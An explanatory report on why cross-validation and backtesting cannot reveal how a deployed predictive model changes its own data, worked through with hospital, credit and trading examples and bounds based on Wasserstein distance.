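# Why cross-validation cannot detect feedback loops between a predictive model and its data

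## What cross-validation measures, and what deployment changes

A predictive model uses what an organisation knows about a case to forecast something it does not know yet. A bank's model predicts an applicant's probability of default from their income and payment history, and a hospital's model predicts a patient's probability of readmission within the month from their chart. The inputs are the model's features, the thing it forecasts is the outcome, and the numbers that fitting adjusts are its parameters, θ. Organisations usually estimate a model's error before deploying it by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model on part of a dataset and scoring it on the rest.

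The estimate can become inaccurate when people act on the predictions. If the bank charges risky-looking applicants a higher rate, some of them may default because of the rate. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the data it is about, usually through the actions it prompts. If the changed data are later used to run, score or retrain the model, the result is a feedback loop. Cross-validation normally uses data generated before deployment, when no one had yet acted on the model's predictions, so the data don't contain these effects.

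### The procedure and its target

Cross-validation comes in several sizes. With five folds, as in Stanford MSE 125's *Trees, Validation, and Bias-Variance*, a chapter from an applied statistics course, it runs like this:

1. Shuffle the cases and deal them into five equal groups, the folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model on the other four.
3. Predict the outcome of every case in the fold set aside, and record the loss, a number for how wrong each prediction was (its squared error, say).
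4. Do the same for each remaining fold, so that every case gets one prediction from a model that never saw it.
5. Average the losses.

Analysts often report discrimination and calibration alongside the average loss. Discrimination, measured by AUC, is how well the model's scores rank cases. AUC is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases with a 70% forecast turn out to have the outcome.

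What is the average loss an estimate of? Write P for the distribution that produced the dataset, meaning the probabilities with which the world turned out cases of each kind. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, take the cases to be independent draws from P and define a model's error as

expected loss = E[ℓ(prediction for X, Y)], where (X, Y) is a new draw from P.

Bates and colleagues prove, for ordinary linear regression, that cross-validation tracks this quantity averaged over the many training sets P might have produced, and gives little information about the particular model in hand. Cross-validation also tends to overstate the error slightly, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out, because accuracy generally improves with more data and each model learns from only part of it (80% with five folds). The usual error bars can be badly off too. In a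 simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

Statisticians know these flaws and have partial repairs for them, but the flaws all concern how accurately cross-validation estimates loss under P. A billion cases would make that estimate nearly perfect, but wouldn't make it an estimate of loss under any other distribution.

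To read that number as a forecast of performance in use, one has to assume more. Stanford MSE 125's *Validation beyond the random split* lists three assumptions:

- The cases are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information and shuffling them does no harm.
- The distribution the model meets in use is the one it learned from.
- The predictions do not affect outcomes. (They must not affect the features or the records either, for reasons that come up below.)

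The last two overlap, since a model that changes its data will usually be applied to a different distribution from the one it was trained on. They are listed separately because they have different causes and an analyst can do different things about them.

### What a better split can expose

Some failures of cross-validation come from splitting the data in the wrong way, and a better split reveals them. Temporal leakage is the most common. Stanford MSE 125 demonstrates it on monthly US retail sales from before 2020. The chapter fits three linear regressions. One predicts from last month's sales and the average of the last three months, another fits a straight line through time, and the third uses the season and the sales of the same month a year earlier. The chapter tests each model on a random 20% of months, and again on every month from January 2013 onwards after fitting it only on the earlier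 years. The score is R², the share of the variation in the test months that the predictions account for (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean).

| Model | R², random split | R², temporal split | Average error, temporal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent months | 0.907 | 0.378 | $27.2bn |
| Linear trend | 0.933 | 0.446 | $26.1bn |
| Seasonal, with year-ago sales | 0.975 | 0.936 | $9.3bn |
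| Same month last year, no fitting | – | 0.847 | $15.9bn |

All three models look excellent under the random split, but under the temporal split two of them predict less accurately than copying last year's figure. In the random split, the training set includes the months just before and after a test month from 2010, so the model only has to interpolate, whereas in the temporal split a test month in 2015 has no training data later than 2012.

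The fall in R² probably overstates the leakage. R² measures the errors relative to the variation in the test months, and a growing series varies less over seven years than over twenty-seven, so errors of the same size give a lower score. The chapter reports the average error only for the temporal split, so the size of this effect is unknown. The comparison with last year's figure is more reliable because both forecasts are tested on the same months, and it still reflects badly on the model.

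A backtest repeats the temporal split at successive cut-off dates, scoring a model on past periods in time order as if it had been in use then. Stanford MSE 125 ran one on the seasonal model over the full series, and the error jumped in 2008–2009 and then much higher in 2020–2021.

Careful splitting can also expose overfitting to the validation set. Suppose an analyst tries two hundred settings of a model and keeps the one with the best cross-validation score. Part of that setting's lead is luck, so its score overstates its performance. A test set of fresh cases from P is enough to fix this, provided nobody looks at it until every decision is final.

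### Drift from outside

The pandemic jump, by contrast, is outside drift, a change in the world that has nothing to do with the model. No backtest in 2019 could have shown it, because the change had not happened yet. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) analyses a simple form of outside drift, in which only the frequency of the outcome changes. For example, a classifier that is right about 90% of defaulters and 70% of everyone else has an accuracy of 80% if half the applicants default. If one in ten defaults, the same classifier's accuracy is 72%, but cross-validation on the first population would still give 80%.

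Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, notes that when data span many differing periods, cross-validation estimates risk under a mixture of past distributions, which is often a poor approximation of the distribution the model will face. Giving recent folds more weight helps under some kinds of drift, so choosing to do so means guessing which kind is under way. In fifty years of US earnings data, the best single predictor of pay switched once, from sex to education in 1983, and equally weighted folds were slow to reflect the switch. In sixteen years of flight delays, the best predictor changed back and forth with the seasons, and equal weights did best when there were 250 or more flights a month.

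An analyst who knows where the model will be deployed can improve on standard cross-validation. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a correction due to Sugiyama and colleagues (2007), which weights each held-out case by how common such cases are in the target population relative to the dataset. It suits covariate shift, where the mix of features changes but their relation to the outcome does not. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) adds that the analyst must know or approximate the target distribution, and that the validation data must cover the cases the model will meet. The analyst can also test the model on data from the target population. Epic Systems, a medical software vendor, reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83 for its sepsis model, but researchers at Michigan Medicine tested it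 on 27,697 of their own hospitalised patients and got 0.63. Stanford MSE 125 attributes the gap to patterns peculiar to one hospital system's patients and coding practices.

These remedies are possible because outside drift goes on whether or not anyone uses the model. A hospital worried about drift can run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions on live cases but nobody sees them, and compare those predictions with outcomes. A silent trial cannot measure a feedback loop, because the loop arises from people acting on the predictions. In *Lecture 16*, the slides for the Stanford course, Udell (2026) therefore prescribes a randomised holdout for feedback loops, in which the organisation withholds the model's predictions, or does not act on them, for a randomly chosen group of cases.

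### A distribution that depends on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the problem its standard form. It replaces the single data distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that arises when the model with parameters θ is deployed. The paper interprets D(θ) causally, as the result of an intervention that sets the deployed model to θ. The map is assumed to stay fixed, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. This rules out drift from outside causes, although real deployments may have both such drift and feedback from the model.

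A model's predictions affect the data through a policy, the written or habitual rule that turns a case and its prediction into an action. The notation D(θ) does not show the policy, but the map from θ to the data distribution depends on it. A bank that never uses its scores has a different map from a bank that uses them to set interest rates, even if both have the same θ.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, write Risk(θ, Q) for the expected loss of model θ on data from a distribution Q, and in that notation the mismatch is easy to see. Leaving aside the averaging over training sets,

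cross-validation estimates Risk(θ, P);
performance in use is Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The second quantity is the deployed risk ("performative risk" in the literature), a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces. θ appears twice in it, as the model making the predictions and as a cause of the data. Perdomo and colleagues treat minimising this risk as a separate problem from finding a performatively stable model, which fits the data its own deployment produces at least as well as any other model would.

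Their toy example illustrates the gap. Each case has a feature X, either +1 or −1, and the outcome occurs with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the effect of the feature itself, and ε sets how strongly the model's score affects the outcome. The model predicts ½ + θX. Suppose μ is 0.2 and nobody received a score before deployment, so the old data lacked the ε term. The outcome then occurred in 70% of cases with X = +1 and 30% of those with X = −1. The best-fitting model has θ = 0.2, predicts these rates exactly, and has an expected squared error of 0.21. With enough data, cross-validation will give an error very close to 0.21.

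If ε is 0, the model's error stays at 0.21 after deployment. If ε is 0.2, the frequencies move to 74% and 26%, and the error falls to 0.194. If ε is −0.2, they move to 66% and 34%, and the error rises to 0.226. The data collected before deployment are the same in all three cases, so cross-validation gives the same score in all three, whichever split is used. When ε is 0.2, the model is also less well calibrated than before, because it predicts 70% where the true frequency is now 74%. Its error falls only because the outcomes have become less uncertain.

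### How a prediction gets into the data

A prediction can change the data by changing the outcome it predicts. A navigation app predicts that a side road will be the quickest way home from a concert, hundreds of drivers take it, and the road jams. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this case to show that this can happen without anyone trying to game the system, since the drivers only want to get home.

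It can also work through the features, when people adapt to the score. The same survey gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts students' success using the number of books in the home. A family who learn this might buy books, which changes the feature but may not change the child's prospects. If it doesn't, the number of books now predicts success less well than it did in the training data.

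Deployment also affects which outcomes get recorded. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives this as a case where later data contain only approved loans. The dataset can become lopsided even if nobody's ability to repay has changed.

A policy can affect the data in several ways at once. If police send more patrols to a district because of a crime forecast, they may record more of the offences committed there, and the patrols may also deter some offences. The first effect raises recorded arrests and the second lowers them, so an analyst cannot work out the size of either effect from the total alone.

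Weather forecasts change what people do without changing the data. People who hear that it will rain take umbrellas, but this does not affect whether it rains, the instruments that measure the rain or the record of it. Climate projections can affect future data because, as Fybish and Susnjak mention, they can inform policies that alter the future environment.

### Effects, loops and direction

A performative effect requires only that a prediction change the data once. If a hospital uses a fixed readmission model for one winter, prevents some readmissions, and then discards the model and its records, there is a performative effect but no feedback loop. Fybish and Susnjak speak of a feedback loop when predictions change the input for future training. This report also uses the term when the changed data are used to evaluate or run the model. The wider definition is useful in cases like credit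 scoring, where a loop can continue without any change to the scoring formula. In a cycle that Stanford MSE 125 takes from the writer Cathy O'Neil, a low score leads to refused loans, the refusals leave the applicant without a credit history, and the missing history keeps the next score low. Pagan (2023) finds in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a model's biases.

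A prediction that affects the outcome can be self-fulfilling, making the predicted outcome more likely, or self-defeating, making it less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give examples from hospitals. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. A forecast that a patient will probably return to the hospital within weeks may prompt a follow-up visit that keeps the patient at home. The idea is much older than machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it through Merton, Morgenstern and Simon, who treated it as a central question of method in the social sciences.

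The direction of the effect does not determine whether it is welcome. The hospital bought the readmission model to prevent the readmissions the model predicts. Perdomo also proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but adds that the predictions that achieve this are often undesirable.

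## Why no split of pre-deployment data can reveal the effect

In Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, the cross-validation score was the same whether the predictions made the outcome less uncertain, made it more uncertain or had no effect on it. This holds for any model, dataset and way of splitting the data, as long as the data come from before anyone acted on the predictions.

### The argument

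There are two premises:

1. An analyst computes a validation score from pre-deployment data and nothing else, apart from the random numbers that shuffle the cases.
2. Two worlds can produce pre-deployment data with the same distribution, P, and still respond differently when someone deploys the model.

If both are true, the score has the same distribution in both worlds. An average loss of 0.12, for example, is equally probable whether or not the predictions will change the outcomes.

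A test based on the score can do no better than chance at detecting whether the model will change its data. Suppose the test raises an alarm 30% of the time in the world with no effect. The score has the same distribution in the world with an effect, so the test raises an alarm 30% of the time there too. It therefore misses 70% of real effects and gives a false alarm in 30% of harmless cases. A more sensitive test would miss fewer effects but give more false alarms, and the two rates would still add up to 100%, as they would if the alarm were decided by drawing lots. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely before seeing the score should still think so afterwards.

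The same reasoning applies to AUC, calibration plots and the error in each subgroup as well as to average loss, because all of them are functions of the same data.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, ask how to find a model with low deployed risk. They conclude that nobody can do this offline, because the distribution map D(θ) is unknown beforehand. Their example is a traffic forecasting system, whose effect on travel times is hard to anticipate without deploying it. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) calls the task intractable for the same reason, and adds that much of the research has turned to performatively stable models instead.

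A simple equation separates what an analyst can estimate in advance from what they can't. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the deployed risk into the model's risk on current data and the change that deployment causes. If the current data come from P, the split is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, P) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, P)].

This is true by definition. Cross-validation estimates the first term on the right. The term in brackets is the effect of deployment, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that, in general, an analyst can learn nothing from the available data about how a model other than the current one would perform once deployed.

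### One hospital, three worlds

Suppose a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a blood marker. Within a month, 60% of the patients with the marker and 10% of those without it died. The hospital fits a model that predicts these rates. For simplicity, assume that every fold has the same rates, and that the next 1,000 patients would too if nobody acted on the predictions.

The deaths number 120 among the marked patients and 80 among the rest, 200 in all. One common validation score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for a survival). Here it is

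(120 × 0.4² + 80 × 0.6² + 80 × 0.9² + 720 × 0.1²) / 1,000 = (19.2 + 28.8 + 64.8 + 7.2) / 1,000 = 0.120.

Pairing each of the 200 patients who died with each of the 800 who survived gives 160,000 pairs for the AUC. The patient who died has the higher score in 120 × 720 = 86,400 of them. The scores tie in 120 × 80 + 80 × 720 = 67,200, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is (86,400 + 33,600) / 160,000 = 0.75.

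The hospital now deploys the model, and the next 1,000 patients arrive.

**World A.** Nobody acts on the predictions. Deaths, Brier score and AUC stay as they were.

**World B.** Doctors treat the flagged patients, and the treatment cuts their risk from 60% to 20%, so only 40 of them die. The unmarked patients contribute 64.8 + 7.2 = 72 to the squared error, as before, so the Brier score is (40 × 0.4² + 160 × 0.6² + 72) / 1,000 = 0.136. With 120 deaths and 880 survivals, there are 105,600 pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in 28,800 pairs, and the scores are tied in 64,000, which gives an AUC of 0.58.

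**World C.** Doctors withdraw care because of the 60% forecast, and the flagged patients' risk rises to 90%. Of the 200, 180 die. The Brier score is (180 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6² + 72) / 1,000 = 0.108. Of the 260 × 740 = 192,400 pairs, 129,600 are in the right order and 61,200 are tied, so the AUC is 0.83.

| | Validation, all worlds | A: no action | B: treatment | C: care withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
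| Deaths, 200 marked patients | 120 | 120 | 40 | 180 |
| Deaths, 800 others | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total deaths | 200 | 200 | 120 | 260 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.136 | 0.108 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Both scores get worse when the doctors save 80 lives and improve when they cause 60 extra deaths. Accuracy and benefit can also rise together, as they would if a treatment cut the unmarked patients' risk from 10% to 1%. But the validation scores were 0.120 and 0.75 before both World B and World C, so nobody could have used them to foresee what happened in World C.

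In Stanford MSE 125's version of World B, clinicians respond to a sepsis alert by treating flagged patients earlier, so fewer of them develop sepsis and the model appears to have deteriorated. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes something close to World C. A model in intensive care wrongly classifies a patient as terminally ill, and clinicians move the patient to palliative care. The patient may then die early, which makes the record match the model's wrong prediction.

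### Can the worlds really share their data?

A sceptic could dispute the second premise. If patients in World B respond to treatment and patients in World C suffer without it, the old records may already contain some trace of the difference.

However, the three worlds can differ even if treatment has the same effects in each. Suppose that in all three, treatment would cut a marked patient's risk to 20% and withdrawing care would raise it to 90%. Then the only difference is what the hospital tells its staff to do with a high score, and management may not decide that until the validation is over. A dataset that closes in June can't contain a decision management makes in July. Even when the decision comes first, staff may ignore it. If doctors treat only half of the flagged patients, 160 people die instead of 120 and the Brier score is 0.128.

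In two simulations of feedback, researchers had to add the effect of the model's predictions by hand because it wasn't in the original records. Perdomo and colleagues took a real credit-scoring dataset and assumed that applicants alter features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. A constant sets how much applicants alter these features, and the team ran the simulation with several values of it. Adam and colleagues started from the records of about 31,000 hospital stays and added a probability that a false positive turns into the recorded outcome. They mostly set it to 1, the worst case, but tried 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 in one experiment. In both studies, the same original dataset led to different later data depending on the value the researchers chose.

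### Better scores, more data and other ways of folding

The problem may lie with scores like AUC. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, criticise AUC as disconnected from the effect of using a model in care, and contrast it with decision-analytic measures, which account for the consequences of decisions. One such measure, net benefit, is the number of patients flagged correctly minus the weighted number flagged wrongly, divided by the total number of patients. The weight is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct flag. If the two are equal, the hospital's model scores (120 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.04.

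It scores 0.04 in all three worlds. The formula counts flagging a patient who would otherwise have died as a benefit, but in World C flagging does no good. A measure like this is useful for choosing a cut-off when the benefit of acting is already known from other evidence, but computing it on pre-deployment data doesn't test whether that benefit exists.

More data won't help either. With 1,000 patients drawn at random, the Brier score in the example would typically fall within about 0.007 of 0.120, and with a million, within about 0.0002. This is true in every world, including the two in which the deployed risk is 0.136 and 0.108. A large dataset may even do some harm, since its narrow error bars are easy to mistake for certainty about the deployed risk.

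Rearranging the folds does not get around the first premise. In nested cross-validation, the analyst uses an inner round of folds to choose the model's settings and an outer round to score the result, which guards against overfitting to the validation set. In grouped cross-validation, the analyst keeps all the records of one patient or clinic in the same fold, so that the score isn't inflated by testing the model on patients or clinics it was trained on. Both methods correct real faults, but they only change how records that the model has not influenced are divided between training and testing.

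A time-ordered split cannot reveal the effect either, because the test period comes after the training data but still before deployment. If a hospital fits the model on data from 2019–2022 and tests it on data from 2023, the doctors in 2023 still treated their patients without seeing a prediction. Stanford MSE 125 warns that even a clean temporal split fails when the model is part of the world it predicts. Backtests of trading strategies and recommender systems have the same defect.

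### Validation at another site

External validation brings in new information by testing a finished model on data from somewhere else, such as a second hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes it as a test of whether performance carries over to independent populations and settings. It can reveal a large drop in performance, as it did for the sepsis model whose AUC fell to 0.63 at Michigan Medicine.

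The second hospital's patients come from their own distribution, P′, so we must change the first premise so that the analyst computes the scores from P and P′ together. If the second hospital was not already acting on the model's predictions, the model has not affected its records either. Both hospitals' records can then be the same in worlds A, B and C, and the argument still holds. The same reasoning applies to any further hospitals.

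External data can expose some failures. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, which costs about twenty times as much, so the training data cover only the patients for whom someone ordered one. If the hospital then runs the model on everyone with an electrocardiogram, the disease will be rarer in that group, and a smaller share of the positive results will probably be correct. This problem is serious, but the hospital can sample the wider population before deployment. It cannot sample the patients of World C, with their 90% death rate, because they don't exist anywhere until doctors start withdrawing care.

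Good performance in external validation also doesn't show whether the model will have any effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that an externally validated model may do nothing for patients if its predictions arrive too late or repeat what clinicians already know. A hospital using such a model would be in World A, but the validation score would be the same in all three worlds.

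If the other site has already deployed the model, its data include the response to the model under that site's policy, staff and treatments. An analyst who wants to use these data must argue that the home hospital will respond in the same way.

### Silent trials

Silent trials are the most serious objection to the first premise. They evaluate the model on live patients in the hospital where it will be used, and are probably as realistic as a test can be without anyone seeing the output.

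Such trials find problems that no split of the old data would. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper by Kwong and colleagues, describes one for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen by a blockage) in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team found changes in the infants' ages, the proportions of left and right kidneys, and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC on two further silent datasets was between 0.85 and 0.91.

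*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* argues strongly for silent trials, stating that "shadow‐mode data reflect the true deployment distribution", including the case mix, variation in image acquisition and workflow context. The statement is fair for those three things, because they are facts about the patients who arrive and the equipment that records them. It is true of outcomes only if nobody's treatment will depend on the prediction, in which case the hospital has little reason to deploy the model.

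In the 1,000-patient example, a silent trial on next year's patients gives a Brier score of 0.120, an AUC of 0.75 and 200 deaths in each of the three worlds, because the new data still come from P. Running the trial for another five years would only measure P more precisely and pick up any outside drift during that time.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which covered 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The model predicted on admission how long each child would stay, and the hospital hid the predictions from clinicians, partly to avoid changing their decisions. This was a sensible way to measure accuracy. But staff who expect a child to stay for nine days may well plan tests, beds and discharge around that number, and six months of hidden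 predictions contain no evidence about how those plans would have affected the stay. Adam and colleagues say that silent trials can't capture the cycle in which a model's errors corrupt its later data, and give this as their reason for using simulations.

Silent trials are still useful. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* distinguishes three kinds of study by what they test. External validation tests whether a fixed model carries over to new patients, institutions and periods. Silent evaluation also tests whether the inputs arrive reliably, how much data is missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. Only an interventional study, in which clinicians see the output, tests whether showing it to them changes their behaviour or their patients' outcomes. The same review warns against treating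 the word "prospective" as evidence of benefit when a system has only run alongside care.

That warning matters because silent trials usually report technical measures such as AUC and precision. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), screened 891 articles from 2015–2025 and found 75 that qualified, the overwhelming majority of which reported such measures. There were no formal guidelines for conducting silent trials, but Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration described in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, is now drafting guidance. That guidance could usefully state that a model with a high AUC in a silent trial may save patients, harm them or make no difference.

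### When the change has a known limit

An analyst who doesn't know how deployment will change the data may still know that the change must be small. In that case, the validation score can be only slightly wrong, which partly answers the argument.

To make this precise, we need to measure how far a distribution has moved. The usual measure in this literature is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth spread over the possible cases, the distance between two heaps is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. In the hospital example, we set the distance between two patients who differ only in whether they died to 1. World B is then 0.08 from P, because 80 patients in 1,000 survive who would otherwise have died. World C is 0.06 from P.

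The second ingredient is how quickly the loss can change from one case to another. A loss is L-Lipschitz in the data if its values for any two cases differ by at most L times the distance between them. With squared error, an unmarked patient with a 10% prediction has a loss of 0.81 if they die and 0.01 if they live, a difference of 0.80. For a marked patient with a 60% prediction, the loss is 0.16 if they die and 0.36 if they live, a difference of 0.20. Changing the marker alters the loss by less than 0.80, so L is 0.8 if changing the outcome and changing the marker each count as distance 1.

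Now suppose that the Wasserstein distance between P and D(θ) is at most Δ. Carry the earth from one heap to the other along the cheapest route. Each bit changes the average loss by at most L times its share of the earth times the distance it travels, and these products add up to at most LΔ. So

|Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, P)| ≤ LΔ.

Apart from sampling error, the validation score can't be wrong by more than LΔ. This bound doesn't apply directly to AUC, which compares pairs of cases and isn't an average of losses. For World B the bound is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, and the actual error is 0.016. For World C the bound is 0.048, and the actual error is 0.012. The bound is loose because L has to cover the unmarked patients, for whom an unexpected outcome increases the loss more, while deployment affects only the marked ones. An analyst who knows that doctors will act only on marked patients, without changing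 anyone else's outcomes, can use 0.2 instead of 0.8 for L. The bounds then equal the actual errors, 0.016 and 0.012.

All of this requires a value for Δ, which pre-deployment data can't provide. The two-worlds argument applies to Δ as well as to the effect itself. Worlds A and B have the same data, but the true distance is 0 in one and 0.08 in the other. Any estimate computed from the data has the same distribution in both worlds, so its average errors in the two must add up to at least 0.08. The same problem affects the methods that *Performative Risk Control* cites for keeping prediction sets reliable across a range of distributions around the training data. To handle feedback, that range must be wide enough to include the effects of deployment, and the required width can't be determined from the training data.

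The value of Δ has to come from causal knowledge outside the dataset. Weather forecasters, for example, know that umbrellas don't affect rain, so they can set Δ to zero, and feedback gives them no reason to distrust a backtest. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that for a traffic app, the sensitivity of the data to the model is roughly proportional to the number of users. An app with 200 users in a large city can hardly affect congestion. When people change their features to get a better score, the sensitivity depends on how easy the features are to manipulate. Such knowledge can suggest whether Δ is small or large, but putting a number on it takes further assumptions. The algorithm that Jagadeesan and colleagues propose takes both the sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant as inputs.

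Hard limits on action are often a better source for a bound on Δ. Suppose the hospital has the staff to change the care of 50 patients in every 1,000, will choose them only from those the model flags, and has no reason to think that other patients will be affected. Then Δ is at most 0.05, and the Brier score after deployment will lie between 0.110 and 0.130. That range may be enough for a statistician, but the hospital wants to know whether the policy helps or harms patients. On the same assumptions, the number of deaths could be anywhere from 150 to 250, because the bound limits the size of the effect without giving its direction.

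Stronger causal knowledge can give the direction of the effect too. If a randomised trial of the treatment found that it cuts the risk for patients like these from 60% to 20%, and the hospital can guarantee that every flagged patient will receive it, an analyst can calculate the 0.136 and the 120 deaths before deployment. The 60% and the 10% in that calculation come from the validation data, but everything that distinguishes World B from the other two worlds comes from the trial and the guarantee.

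### Data from an earlier model or policy

So far the old data have come from a time when nobody acted on predictions, but many organisations already act on them. A bank about to replace its credit score has years of records from customers whose interest rates depended on the previous score, and a hospital may already treat patients flagged by a paper guideline more aggressively. Such records contain responses to something like the new model.

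The two-worlds argument still applies, because two worlds could be identical under the old model and differ under the new one. An analyst can rule this out only by assuming some connection between the responses to the two models. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that similar models produce similar data. If the old and new models have parameters φ and θ, they assume that the Wasserstein distance between D(φ) and D(θ) is at most ε‖θ − φ‖, where the analyst has to supply ε. The earlier bound then holds with ε‖θ − φ‖ in place of Δ, so scoring the new model on the old model's data gives its deployed risk to within Lε‖θ − φ‖. This margin is wider for a redesign than for a minor update.

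Records that span a change of model or policy can reveal the effect. In the coin example, the outcome has probability ½ + μX + εθX. Suppose an earlier model with θ = 0.1 was in use, and the outcome occurred in 72% of cases with X = +1. That figure alone fits a feature effect μ of 0.22 with no feedback just as well as μ = 0.20 with a feedback strength ε of 0.2. But suppose the organisation also kept records from before that model, when θ was 0 and the frequency was 70%. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by 0.1 gives ε = 0.2, and the analyst can then forecast a frequency of 74% for a new model with θ = 0.2.

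The subtraction works only if the response is linear and nothing else changed. If a recession had raised the frequency by two points, the records would look identical, but ε would be zero. Joshi and colleagues recommend that developers use a more general family of methods, off-policy evaluation, before any clinical trial. These methods use past decisions and their outcomes to simulate what a new policy would have done. Joshi and colleagues caution that the methods' assumptions may not hold in practice and that developers must check how much the answer depends on them.

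## Backtesting: what replaying the past leaves out

In a backtest, or walk-forward validation, the analyst refits the model at each new cut-off date. Each fit uses either all the data up to that date (an expanding window) or only a fixed number of recent years (a sliding window). A sliding window helps when older data come from conditions that no longer hold.

In its backtest of US retail sales, Stanford MSE 125 calculated a separate error for each year from 2005 to 2025, which showed that errors jumped during the financial crisis and the pandemic. A single average over all the years would have obscured those jumps. A random split can't show when a model fails, because each fold mixes months from the whole period.

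A backtest replays a fixed record. If a trading model would have bought a share on 3 March, the test still uses the price recorded on 4 March, which formed without that purchase. In real use, the purchase might change the next day's price. That price is both the outcome of the first prediction and a feature for the next one, so the effects can build up from day to day. A backtest leaves out these effects because every new row comes from the record. Anyone who reads the result as a forecast of live performance is assuming that history would have been the same had the model been in use.

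### Price impact

Suppose a stock trades at $50.00, and a fund has found a signal after which the price rises an average of 5 cents by the next day. The fund plans to buy 100,000 shares at each signal and sell them a day later. In the backtest, it buys at $50.00 and sells at $50.05, making $5,000 a trade.

In the market, only some of those shares are on offer at $50.00. Once the fund has bought them, it must pay $50.01, then $50.02 and so on, for an average of $50.04. Suppose the price recovers overnight and rises to $50.05, as the signal predicted. Selling 100,000 shares uses up the best bids in the same way, so the fund gets an average of $50.01 and loses 3 cents a share, or $3,000.

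Traders call this movement price impact. If it grows in proportion to the size of the order, the fund's results look like this:

| Shares per trade | Impact, each way | Profit in the backtest | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 cent | $1,250 | $750 |
| 50,000 | 2 cents | $2,500 | $500 |
| 100,000 | 4 cents | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
| 200,000 | 8 cents | $10,000 | −$22,000 |

The backtested profit doubles whenever the order doubles, but the real profit is zero at 62,500 shares. The signal is still real, because the price does tend to rise by 5 cents when the fund doesn't trade.

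Careful analysts subtract an allowance for trading costs from a backtest. But an allowance of 2 cents a share would only reduce the $5,000 to $3,000, and the fund would still lose money in actual trading. To choose the right allowance, the fund needs to know how its own orders move prices, and the recorded prices reflect only other people's orders. For someone trading 100 shares, the impact is close to zero, so this objection hardly matters.

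### Luck in the choice of strategy

A strategy can also do worse than its backtest because of backtest overfitting, in which an analyst tries many strategies and keeps the one that did best by luck. Suppose an analyst tests 200 unrelated strategies on ten years of data, and each has monthly returns that vary randomly around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of 4%. Each strategy's ten-year average then has a standard error of 4% / √120, or about 0.37% a month. The best of the 200 will typically be about 2.75 standard errors above zero, so it will appear to earn about 1% a month.

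Testing on new data can show that the winner was just lucky, as it can with overfitted model settings. The winner's expected return over the next ten years of recorded prices is zero. The fund with the 5-cent signal would pass the same test, because the 5 cents would still be there in new prices from a market it hasn't traded in.

Once real money is involved, both faults produce returns below the backtest's, so one disappointing strategy isn't enough to tell which fault is responsible or how much each contributed.

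### What happens after a predictor is published

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a way to separate luck from the response of investors. They collected 97 variables that peer-reviewed studies had reported to predict which stocks would do better than others, such as company size or recent returns. For each variable, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. They then compared each portfolio's returns over three periods.

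| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

These averages fall to 31% and then 55% below the original. McLean and Pontiff prefer a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, which gives declines of 26% and 58%.

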